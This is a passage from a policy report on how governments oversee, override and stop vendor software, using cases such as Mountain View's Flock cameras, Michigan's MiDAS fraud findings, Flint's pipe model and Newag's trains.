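Mountain View's first Flock Safety license plate camera went live on August 14, 2024. A "nationwide" search setting was on from August to November of that year, and several federal agencies searched that camera's data, according to the city's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). A "statewide" setting gave unapproved California agencies access to 29 of the city's 30 cameras until the police turned it off on January 5, 2026. More than 250 agencies made about 600,000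 unauthorized searches this way, according to the City of Berkeley's recommendations on surveillance technology (2026).

The city said that Flock had turned on the nationwide setting without its permission or knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker than the statement suggests. The Mountain View Voice (2026) reported that the police later acknowledged in a report to the council that a "single click" on the administrative page could switch either search on or off. The police report also said that Flock could not explain how the searches had been enabled because the relevant logs did not exist at the time. A city employee could in principle have enabled them. But the police said that Flock had never shown them the settings during meetings or training, and officials in nearby Los Altos made the same complaint about their cameras, according to San José Spotlight's *Out-of-state police access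 Silicon Valley license plate readers*. Two cities with the same problem make a default or an action by Flock more likely than an accidental click.

According to the city, Flock replied that it had improved its systems and no longer enables sharing outside California. That addresses the nationwide setting but not the question of who may turn on statewide searches. Because records are missing, nobody can determine whether the federal searches returned any Mountain View plates.

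The police had been auditing outside access at random intervals and had found no violations. They discovered the settings through a separate "network" audit, which the chief said followed a records request from the newspaper. He turned off all the cameras on February 2, and on February 24 the council voted unanimously to end the contract, for which the city had paid $154,650. Mountain View had the authority to change the settings and could have stopped the searches on the first day with one click, but its police didn't know there was a setting to change. The police report listed as one of its lessons that a city should assign someone to check permissions, logs and settings before a system goes live.

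### Chicago's yellow lights

A city can also change a rule itself without announcing it. Chicago's red-light cameras record how long the light was yellow before a car ran the red. Until early 2014, the city had its vendor, Redflex, reject any case with a recorded yellow under 3.0 seconds. After Xerox took over in February, the city told it to accept cases with yellows as short as 2.9 seconds, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014).

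The city's transportation department said it had issued about 77,000 tickets in 2014 with a recorded yellow of 2.9 seconds, worth $7.7 million at $100 each, DNAinfo (2014) reported. The city had changed only which recordings counted. The inspector general found no evidence that it had shortened the yellow lights at the intersections he examined, and the cameras could not affect the signals. Some coverage gave the impression that the city had shortened the lights, including the ABA Journal headline *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says*.

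The lower cutoff had a technical rationale. An industry standard lets a signal's timing vary by a tenth of a second, and Xerox's equipment dropped extra decimals instead of rounding, so a yellow of 2.999 seconds appeared as 2.9. But the city did not announce the new cutoff, and some administrative judges who heard drivers' appeals dismissed tickets because of it. On September 22 the city told Xerox to stop processing such tickets for the time being. The inspector general suggested that the city either return to three seconds or document the lower cutoff and make the policy public.

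His review also describes an unexplained change in one camera's trigger speed. Redflex cameras were supposed to ignore cars moving slower than 15 miles per hour, but for about seven weeks in 2011, the camera at 119th and Halsted reacted to cars moving as slowly as 5 miles per hour, which produced 1,618 extra tickets. A technician checked the camera during that period and noted no problem with the speed setting. Some of Redflex's maintenance records were stored on computers at the intersections, and Xerox erased their hard drives when it took over, so the inspector general could not rule out a deliberate change. He suggested the city publish settings such as the trigger speed and report every change to them.

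### Updates that add AI

Some cities treat AI as a feature they can refuse, as Everett does in its contract with Govstream. This works well for a chatbot in the corner of a screen, but much less well when AI does part of a job the city needs done. If Marlow's program uses a language model to read scanned leases, switching off the AI leaves every lease unread until staff can read it by hand. If competing products also use models for this job, threatening to switch vendors won't get Marlow an AI-free version either.

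A right that covers only what the contract calls "AI" also leaves out many important changes. Florida's postpartum coverage, Mountain View's search settings and Chicago's yellow-light cutoff all involved ordinary rules and switches. It would be better for a contract to cover any change that could alter who gets a benefit, who gets a ticket or who can see the data, however the vendor builds it.

Advance notice of such changes is the cheapest protection. A useful notice would list every new or altered setting, its default and the decisions it could affect. New sharing features should start switched off, and the system should log who changes a setting and when. The city should keep its own copy of that log, since Flock had no record for the crucial months and Xerox wiped some of Redflex's. But Marlow could stop a bad update only if the contract also let the city delay it.

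If the update were delayed, Marlow could test it by running old claims through both versions and having caseworkers examine every claim that came out differently. If an update wrongly freezes one payment in 200, a random sample of 200 claims has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of containing no such error, and a sample of 600 has about a 5% chance. To catch errors that affect only a small group, such as people who share a lease with a brother, Marlow would need to include extra claims from that group.

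Some errors will get through anyway, and then the city needs a right to *roll back*, or return to the previous version. Vendors have good reasons to resist a broad version of this right. A company that hosts one program for 50 cities may be unable to keep an old copy running for one of them, and the old version may have a security hole or contain a rule that the legislature has since repealed. In Florida, the problem the state employee described was that the system had gone back to an earlier rule. Marlow might do better to ask for the ability to restore its own thresholds and sharing settings separately from the rest of the program. It would also need a list of everyone whose claim the faulty version decided, because restoring the old settings does not release payments that the program has already frozen.

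## Overriding a single decision

In Marlow, a caseworker with a case override is responsible for releasing wrongly frozen payments. She needs the reasons for a score, time to check them, and a control that works. Once she releases a payment, the program must not freeze it again overnight or send the file to the fraud investigator anyway. She must also be able to disagree with the program without any added burden. If releasing a payment takes a written justification and a manager's signature, while leaving it frozen takes one click, most payments will stay frozen.

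From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection program that gave its staff almost no means of overriding individual decisions. Court records describe the program in unusual detail.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan hired FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, on August 29, 2011, to adapt its off-the-shelf GenTax software for unemployment insurance. FAST agreed to configure "almost all aspects of" the new Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and to train the state unemployment agency's staff, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. A second company, CSG Government Solutions, advised the agency and managed the project.

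Reports of MiDAS's price differ because they count different things. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) calls it a $47 million system. Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan's unemployment system. Now, he's struggling to fix it* reports that the state had paid FAST more than $51 million since 2011, which includes years of work after the launch. CSG had a separate contract, which reached about $18.4 million in January 2014, according to a contract record from the Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget.

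FAST wrote the code, but the agency supplied the rules. These were *logic trees*, branching questions that lead from the facts of a claim to a finding, and an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled them. Michigan therefore had the configuration authority that many governments lack. After the system went live in October 2013, a typical case ran like this:

1. The program compared the wages an employer had reported with what the claimant had reported, and flagged any discrepancy.
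2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper.
3. If no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly lied. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional.
4. It issued notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages.

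The program could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. Some discrepancies came from the agency's own arithmetic, which spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period. One notice listed a claimant's earnings as exactly $733.45 in every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. Somebody who earned a quarter's wages in its first month and then lost the job would therefore seem to have been working while collecting benefits. The penalties made such errors very expensive. The agency charged one woman $7,095 for overpaid benefits, plus a $28,380 penalty.

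Agency staff took part in many of these cases, but that often changed little. An employee could open a case and make the fraud finding, but would apply the same logic trees, which treated a claimant as having committed fraud even if the claimant had moved and never seen the questionnaire. The records could also make the program's work look like a person's. In one woman's file, an employee had opened three cases, and the program had then moved each one from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who reviewed the file still concluded that an examiner had made the findings.

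CSG had recommended that the program only propose decisions and that an examiner review them, but the agency chose automatic findings instead. Under CSG's advice, an examiner could have overridden the program only with a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture" in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Both the approval requirement and the push to find more fraud would have discouraged examiners from overriding the program.

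The lawyer who led the policy unit testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees but that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The head of the unit that collected the debts had no power to stop collection. When people called to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. In August 2015, after employees warned that the system was finding fraud too often, the agency's director ordered the automatic findings shut off.

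Claimants could also challenge a finding themselves. State law let them ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appellate commission and finally a court, according to a 2023 federal appeals court ruling (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims, partly because these appeals were available before the state took any money from the four plaintiffs.

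In practice, few claimants appealed. Of 67,739 cases from the MiDAS period, appeals resolved 4,955 (about 7%), and in the other 62,784 the claimant never appealed. Many people learned of the fraud finding after the deadline to appeal had passed. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's report on the state audit.

Even a timely appeal did not always stop collection. Grant Bauserman protested on time when the agency demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014. The hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). An override may come too late to help unless it also pauses the software's next actions.

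### What the state found when it looked again

The best-known statistic about MiDAS is a 93% error rate. It comes from an early review of 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the reviewed cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

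| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, decided by the program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. The 93% and 85% error rates therefore measure false accusations of fraud, not the share of accused people who owed nothing.

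Sending a case to an investigator may have cut the error rate in half, but the agency did not choose these cases at random, and the ones it referred may have looked more suspicious to begin with. Even if referral did halve the rate, the result was poor, because the agency still reversed 44% of the fraud findings in the cases it referred.

Estimates of how many people were affected also vary. The Associated Press reported that at least 20,000 people were wrongly accused, which fits the early review. The full review involved 49,910 people, including those the agency had accused correctly. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency has since put the number of wrongly accused people at about 40,000. That is plausible but perhaps a little high, since the agency reversed 43,928 findings and some people had more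 than one.

The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Critics pointed out that this did not cover the late fees and court costs families had run up. The agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to legislative analysts cited in MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

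A separate class action against the agency took much longer (claimants also sued FAST and CSG). The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Because of a 2019 ruling on filing deadlines, only people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015 could share in it. Bridge Michigan reported that there were more than 3,000 of them, so the average share was below $6,700 even before legal fees. Most of the people the agency had wrongly accused got only a reversal and perhaps a refund.

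Michigan is now replacing MiDAS. In 2022 it chose Deloitte, the firm behind many Medicaid systems, for a ten-year contract worth more than $78 million, and the new system was due to be fully operational in 2025 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system*, 2022). The tax half is running, but the agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* still listed the benefits half for "later in 2026."

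### When overriding reduces errors

Overruling software helps only if staff are right often enough when they do it, so MiDAS alone does not show that they should overrule it as often as they can.

Suppose a program makes *N* yes-or-no decisions. Staff override a share *o* of them and are right in a share *a* of those overrides. Each correct override removes an error, and each mistaken one creates an error, so the number of errors falls by

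*N·o·a − N·o·(1 − a) = N·o·(2a − 1)*.

If staff override 1,000 of 10,000 decisions and are right 70% of the time, they fix 700 errors and create 300, a net reduction of 400 errors. If they are right 40% of the time, they fix 400 and create 600, a net increase of 200. If staff are right less than half the time, an agency that only wants fewer errors would do better to forbid overrides.

The share *a* depends on the program as well as on the staff. With MiDAS, an employee who cleared all 22,427 cases in the early review without opening a file would have been right 93% of the time. A more accurate program's results are much harder to improve. Suppose Marlow's program gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, and a caseworker who checks every claim catches 60% of the errors but mistakenly overrules 5% of the correct results. She fixes 300 claims and spoils 475, so only 39% of her overrides are right and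 the city ends up with 175 more errors. She would help more by concentrating on claims where she has information the program lacks, such as whose wages it counted.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Let *F* be the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a missed fraud, and let *p* be the share of flags that are false. Letting a flag stand costs *pF* on average, while dropping it costs *(1 − p)M*. If those are the only two choices, letting it stand is justified only when

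*M/F > p/(1 − p)*.

At a 93% false-positive rate, a missed fraud would have to do more than 13 times as much harm as a false accusation to justify the accusations. At 85%, it would have to do nearly six times as much. Michigan seems unlikely to have met either test. A missed fraud cost the state the overpaid benefits, but a false accusation could cost a claimant up to four times that amount in penalties and sometimes led to bankruptcy.

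When 44% of flags are wrong, the threshold drops to about 0.8, so letting the flags stand could be defensible. But an agency can also investigate. If both kinds of error cost $5,000, letting a flag stand costs $2,200 on average and dropping it costs $2,800, so an investigation that always found the truth would be worth up to $2,200. When 93% of flags are wrong, the same investigation would be worth only $350, because dropping the flag is already right 93% of the time. Human review is most valuable when a program's flags are informative but far from certain. If the flags are nearly always wrong, the agency should stop using them.

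### Can officials tell when the software is wrong?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. A program shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a while, a technical fault fed wrong data into some of the scores without the workers' knowledge. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the program should have shown.

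The workers responded to the program after the county introduced it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. One likely reason is that they had heard or read the allegation and could look up the family's history themselves, so a score based on missing records could look odd to them.

The study does not show how often the workers were right. A score counts as wrong in the study if it differs from what the same program would have calculated from correct data, but a correctly calculated score can still misjudge a family. The workers may also be better at spotting data faults than bad rules, because a bad rule produces the same result every time and soon looks normal.

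*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that nearly all of them depend on people being able to judge an algorithm's advice, which people mostly cannot do. In the experiments he reviews, people often defer to bad advice and reject good advice, and explaining the advice does not reliably help. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make a faulty program look safe and leave front-line staff to take the blame for it. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

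*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, on real cases before one judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the court uses a risk score when deciding whether to require cash bail. The judge saw the score and its recommendation in a random share of cases. Seeing them did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate, but decisions made by the algorithm alone would have been worse than the judge's. An experiment on one judge can't establish how benefits officers behave, but it is evidence against both replacing the official and assuming that an official with a score must do better than one without.

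These results are consistent once we account for what information people had and how they were allowed to use it. Allegheny's workers could check a score against the allegation and the family's records. Many of the people in Green's experiments had little beyond the algorithm's advice and a short description of the case. Michigan's examiners had files, but they had to follow rules about what to conclude from an unanswered questionnaire. I expect caseworkers to catch a fair number of errors when they have independent facts and permission to use them, but very few when they have only a score.

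### Flint's lead pipes

Officials can also overrule a good model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. After lead contaminated the drinking water in Flint, Michigan, the city had to replace thousands of lead and galvanized steel service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main. The city had poor records of which homes had lead or galvanized steel lines, and the only sure way to find out was to dig. University researchers built a model that estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous pipe, using details such as the home's age and location and the results of earlier digs.

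In 2017, crews in Flint dug at 8,833 homes and found pipes to replace at 6,228, or about 70%, as Madrigal (2019) reported in The Atlantic's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint*. The city then hired the engineering company AECOM to manage the work, and AECOM set the model aside. By mid-December 2018, crews in that year's program had dug at 10,531 properties and found pipes to replace at 1,567, or about 15%.

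The model's choices had been hard to defend in public. A crew might dig up one yard and skip the house next door, and some neighborhoods got far more digging than others. City leaders wanted work in every ward, and digging up whole blocks was easier to explain to residents. It also let families whose pipes turned out to be copper stop worrying about them. But each of those digs delayed one at a home more likely to have lead.

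The drop from 70% to 15% somewhat overstates the effect of abandoning the model. Crews had already dug at many of the likeliest homes, so the hit rate would probably have fallen anyway, but probably not that far. In 2019 the city agreed to return to the model in a court settlement with residents' groups and environmental advocates.

Elected officials are entitled to prefer equal treatment of wards to a higher hit rate. But if Flint had published separate hit rates for the digs the model recommended and for all other digs, residents could have seen within weeks how much accuracy the city was giving up. Marlow could do the same by recording a reason for every override and later checking a sample of claims, including those where the caseworker agreed with the program.

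### What the law requires

American unemployment agencies already face a federal rule on how they make fraud findings. In September 2015, a U.S. Labor Department official told Michigan that every fraud finding must follow "a complete investigation" and a chance to rebut the allegation, and that an automated system may not make the finding. The director of Michigan's unemployment agency replied that staff had found no such limit in the regulations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The Labor Department formally found a violation that November.

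Michigan had by then changed its practice. Trained staff now investigate and decide every fraud case, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). A federal settlement made the new practices binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The state also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The word "solely" makes that law weaker than the federal requirement of a complete investigation, since an employee might satisfy the state law by glancing at a file and agreeing with the computer.

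The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the vendor and the agency. Article 14 requires the vendor of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and reclaiming benefits already paid. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for these uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

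Neither article sets a minimum time per case or protects an employee who disagrees with the software more often than a manager would like. The act may also not cover programs like MiDAS, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people. Michigan used MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people, though the judge in the Michigan case called the program "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

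New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, came closer to describing a usable override. As the legislature first passed it, state agencies could not use automated decision-making to deliver public assistance without continuing human review. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions. Amendments in 2025 shifted the act's emphasis toward an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of the tools agencies use in hiring. An agency can still copy the original standard into a contract and require the vendor's software to show reviewers the facts behind each result and pause collection during their review.

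## Stopping the system in an emergency

In August 2015, the director of Michigan's unemployment agency shut off the automatic findings of its fraud-detection program, which had been running for 22 months. The director did not need the vendor's permission because the agency controlled the program's rules. A city that rents its software may need the vendor's permission, and the contract determines how long the city has to wait for it.

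Contracts deal with a failing system in four main ways.

| Contract term | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension right | Lets the city stop using the software at once and keep the contract | The city needs something else to run |
| Cure period | Gives the vendor time to fix a breach | The fault keeps doing harm unless the city can also suspend |
| Step-in right | Lets the city, or someone it appoints, take over running the service | The city needs the code, the passwords and people who understand them |
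| Termination | Ends the contract | The city has to replace the software, which can take years |

A *cure period*, often 30 days, gives the vendor time to fix a problem before the city can cancel the contract. Without one, a city could cancel a five-year contract over a bug that an engineer could fix within days. But if the contract offers nothing faster, the city has no quick way to stop the system in an emergency. Everett's contract with Govstream avoids this by also including an immediate stop.

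The cure period may also never start, because it usually runs from notice of a breach, and a wrong decision by the algorithm is not always a breach. A city with no other remedy could spend weeks arguing about whether the vendor breached the contract.

*Step-in rights* are common in contracts for roads, hospitals and prisons. They suit services with people and equipment on site. For example, a city can put a new manager in charge of a bus depot and keep using the same buses. Hosted software is harder to take over, especially if the vendor serves 50 cities from the same servers and can't hand them to one city without exposing the data of the other 49.

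### Who can stop it and who can restart it

Suppose a faulty update reaches Marlow's program at six on a Friday evening. If the contract requires a council vote or a letter to the vendor's legal department to stop the program, it will run all weekend. A better clause would authorize the benefits director, and a deputy who can act at night, to stop it.

The clause should also let the director stop the system on little evidence. To prove a breach, Marlow would probably need the vendor's logs, which the vendor would have no reason to hand over quickly. But the director can see from the city's own payment records if twice as many people lost their benefits today as yesterday. A trigger based on that number will sometimes go off for an innocent reason, such as a filing deadline the day before. The city would then have to do the work manually for a day or so.

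Vendors can fairly object that a city might use an easy stop to avoid paying. The contract can address this by settling payment afterward. Marlow would stop the program first, then owe the normal fees for the time it was off unless the vendor turned out to be at fault.

The power to restart matters as much. If the vendor can switch the program back on when its engineers think they have fixed it, Marlow's suspension lasts only as long as the vendor agrees with it. The city should decide when to restart the program, after testing the repaired version on old cases. In return, the vendor could ask for a deadline for that test, so that an overcautious official can't leave a working program off for a year.

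### What each day of delay costs

Suppose Marlow also rents a program that reviews ongoing benefit cases, and a faulty update makes it wrongly close 200 cases a day. If the city has to wait while the vendor uses the full 30-day cure period, the program wrongly closes 6,000 cases, compared with at most 200 if the city can suspend it within 24 hours.

The suspension right therefore prevents 5,800 wrongful closures, but the fallback has costs too. Let *k* be the number of wrongful closures a day and *h* the harm from each one. Let *c* be the daily cost of the fallback, *S* the cost of setting it up, and *n* the number of days it would run. Stopping is better when

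*S + nc < nkh*.

If the fault wrongly closes 200 cases a day and each closure does $500 of harm, counting lost benefits and the work of reopening the case, it costs $100,000 a day. If the fallback costs $280,000 to set up and $30,000 a day in overtime, stopping the system saves $70,000 a day after the setup cost, so it pays off if the repair would take more than four days. If the fallback cost more than $100,000 a day, stopping would never pay off.

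A fallback may also do more harm each day it continues, because work piles up. Suppose the same program approves 1,500 new applications a day and caseworkers can approve only 500 by hand. The queue then grows by 1,000 applicants each day the program is off. If the program clears the queue as soon as it restarts, applicants will have waited a total of 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 days after a shutdown of *n* days. If someone loses 45 days of benefits with each wrongful closure, recipients would have lost 200 × 45 × *n* days of benefits had the program stayed on.

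| Days the program is off | Days of benefits saved for recipients | Days of waiting for applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45,000 | 15,000 |
| 17 | 153,000 | 153,000 |
| 29 | 261,000 | 435,000 |

If a day of waiting is as bad as a day of lost benefits, a stop longer than 17 days does more harm than the fault. Using the right to stop the whole program could therefore make things worse if the vendor needs the full month.

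Marlow would do better to stop only the closures and let the program keep approving applications, though the city would then keep paying some people who no longer qualify. If the program also makes 800 correct closures a day and the benefit is $20 a day, holding all closures for 29 days costs the city about $7 million, but people entitled to benefits receive about $5.2 million that the program would have withheld. The hold is worthwhile if wrongly withholding a dollar from a poor family does at least a third more harm than overpaying a dollar, which seems likely when the dollar was for rent. Caseworkers could reduce the cost by checking some of the held closures by hand.

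### Louisville's school buses

In August 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools (JCPS) in Louisville, Kentucky, had no working fallback for its new bus routes. The district had hired AlphaRoute, a Boston-area company, in November 2022 to optimize its bus routes and its *bell schedule*, which sets when schools start and end. It paid at least $265,000, according to WHAS11's *What we know about AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS hired*.

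On August 9 the district introduced three major changes, WHAS11 reported. One was a plan that let students from downtown and the West End choose between a neighborhood school and one farther away. Schools also opened that day with new start times and fewer bus routes. Some children did not get home until almost 10 p.m., according to WDRB headlines (2023). The district closed its schools the next day, and WDRB reported that they stayed closed for a week.

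The superintendent, Marty Pollio, initially defended the routes and blamed the way the district had implemented them. Some students had missed their stops, and some adults had not been there to meet younger children, so drivers waited, circled the block or went back to the school. The district had also made mistakes tagging students with bus numbers. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that drivers had no turn-by-turn GPS and followed printed directions.

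The school board then paid the consulting firm Prismatic Services $224,913 for an audit, almost as much as it had paid for the routes. The 248-page report drew on more than 200 interviews, according to WDRB. Prismatic criticized staff for relying on "gut feelings" about how many students would ride. It also found that the district lacked the technology for such an overhaul and that AlphaRoute's work was "sub-optimal", WHAS11 reported. The district had hired AlphaRoute without competitive bids and never checked its references, although the company had a history of botched rollouts, according to Louisville Public Media (2024).

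The sharpest dispute is over several thousand stops that district staff added after AlphaRoute delivered its routes in July. AlphaRoute complained that staff had not accounted for the extra time these stops would take. The auditors concluded that staff had to add them because the routes left out thousands of students, including nearly everyone at two schools. AlphaRoute called this "100% untrue" and said it had built complete routes for every school and that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop (Louisville Public Media, 2024).

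The two sides may have been counting from different lists of students. A signed record of which students the July routes covered would have settled the question, and a contract could have required one before the district accepted the work.

Prismatic's founder also argued that the district would hardly have needed to cut bus service to its magnet schools the following year if AlphaRoute's work had not been at fault (Clark, 2024). This is weak evidence, because a district without enough drivers might have had to cut service even with perfect routes. She also pointed out that AlphaRoute had left many of the audit's findings undisputed, which is stronger evidence.

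The district's managers accepted nearly all of the audit's recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor presented them, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024).

JCPS was free to abandon AlphaRoute's routes on the first evening, but it couldn't simply bring back the previous year's routes, which fitted the old start times and the old pattern of school choices. Closing the schools was the only fast way to stop using the new ones. The district could have preserved a fallback by keeping the old start times until the new routes had passed a full rehearsal, or by changing a few schools first. Either would have been difficult because the final routes arrived about a month before classes began.

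### The Medicaid pause of 2023

Sometimes a higher authority stops the system. During the pandemic, states kept most people on Medicaid without checking whether they still qualified. When the checks resumed in 2023, states had to try to renew people automatically, using data they already held, before asking them for paperwork.

Some state systems checked Medicaid eligibility for whole households at once, although children can qualify when their parents earn too much to. If a system could not confirm that the parents qualified, it sent the family a request for more information. If nobody replied, it ended coverage for everyone, including children the state already knew were eligible.

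CMS warned the states about the problem on August 30. On September 21 it announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage (CMS, *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*, 2023). Some reports refer to 30 states, while Lieb (*Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors*, 2023) counts 29 states and the District of Columbia. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that the error had affected more than 100,000 people (Becker's, *HHS pauses procedural Medicaid disenrollments in 30 states*).

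CMS told the states to pause *procedural* terminations (those for incomplete paperwork) for the people the error could affect. It did not require the states to shut down their eligibility systems. A state could avoid the pause only if it could ensure that the error would not remove anyone eligible.

This worked well as an emergency stop for several reasons. CMS oversees Medicaid and pays much of its cost, so it did not have to prove that a vendor had breached a contract. Leaving people covered did not require thousands of caseworkers to process renewals by hand. States could also hold back terminations before their contractors, including Deloitte, had rewritten any code. The main cost was covering some people who no longer qualified.

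Daniel Tsai, the federal Medicaid director, said some states would be ready to resume all terminations by the end of September and others would need months, according to a Washington Post report quoted by KFF Health News. Checking that states followed the rules took much longer. In November 2024, CMS was still telling states what evidence to submit by the end of that year to show that they met federal renewal requirements, according to CBPP's *Unwinding Watch*. Those requirements cover more than the household error, so the date does not show that any state took that long to fix it.

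The order came late for the people who had already lost coverage, and restoring it could not undo a missed appointment or prescription. These people were only a fraction of everyone who had left Medicaid in the preceding months (HFMA, *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*, 2023). States could have acted sooner, since nine had already paused procedural terminations by July while they worked on complying with the renewal rules (Animashaun, *Nine States Pause Medicaid Procedural Terminations*, 2023).

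### Trains that would not start

In Poland, researchers reported that a manufacturer had built its trains with a way to stop them. Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, had 11 Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag and used another company, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), to maintain them. In 2022, several of the trains would not start after SPS had serviced them.

More than half of these trains were out of service, so the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand zlotys a day. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one, according to RailTarget. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who spent two months analyzing the software and got the trains running again, according to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair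 trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*.

The allegations became public in December 2023. Trains reportedly failed to start after another company serviced them or after they traveled a million kilometers, and several stopped working after November 21, 2022, for no apparent reason. Poland's antitrust and law enforcement authorities took up the case, according to Rollingstock.

Newag denies the allegations. Railway Supply reported that the company said "Our software is clean" and called the reports defamation. SPS stood by the researchers. Newag (2025) argued in a January document that it had no reason to cause faults because maintenance was only about 5% of its business and it depended on a reputation for reliable trains. This is a reasonable point about motive, although a small line of business can still be worth protecting from a competitor, and it doesn't establish what the code does.

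In March 2024 Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began inspecting a different contract, under which Newag had supplied 17 trains to the West Pomeranian region. The inspectors were looking at "technical solutions" that Newag may have used in the trains, according to the bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued SPS and the Dragon Sector researchers in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. When the copyright case began on August 28, 2024, Newag was seeking almost six million zlotys, about €1.4 million. *Newag admits* (Woźniak) reports that the company also acknowledged that the researchers had not modified the trains' software.

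That acknowledgment is useful evidence because, if the researchers got the trains moving without changing the software, the software probably already contained both the condition that blocked the trains and a way to clear it. This is consistent with either a hidden lock against competitors or a badly documented safety feature. Either way, the railway could not restart trains it needed for its timetable, and its repair company had to pay for the delay.

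### The buses inside the mountain

Oslo's public transport agency, Ruter, looked for this kind of dependence before anything had gone wrong. In 2025 it tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. It ran the tests inside a mountain to block outside signals.

The Chinese bus, made by Yutong, could receive software updates over the air, but the Dutch bus could not. Yutong could also run diagnostics remotely, and a Romanian SIM card gave it access over the mobile network to the system that controls the battery and power supply. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong could in theory use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever done so, or that it could steer the bus remotely.

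The maker did not appear to be able to watch passengers. Ruter first said that the cameras were not connected to the internet, but its June 2026 update, *How we work with preparedness and security*, corrects this. The cameras send images over the internet, but only to the bus operators and through equipment added later.

The test also showed that Ruter could protect the Yutong bus by isolating it, because the bus's critical systems had only one connection to the outside world. By June 2026 the agency could monitor and delay signals sent to the bus.

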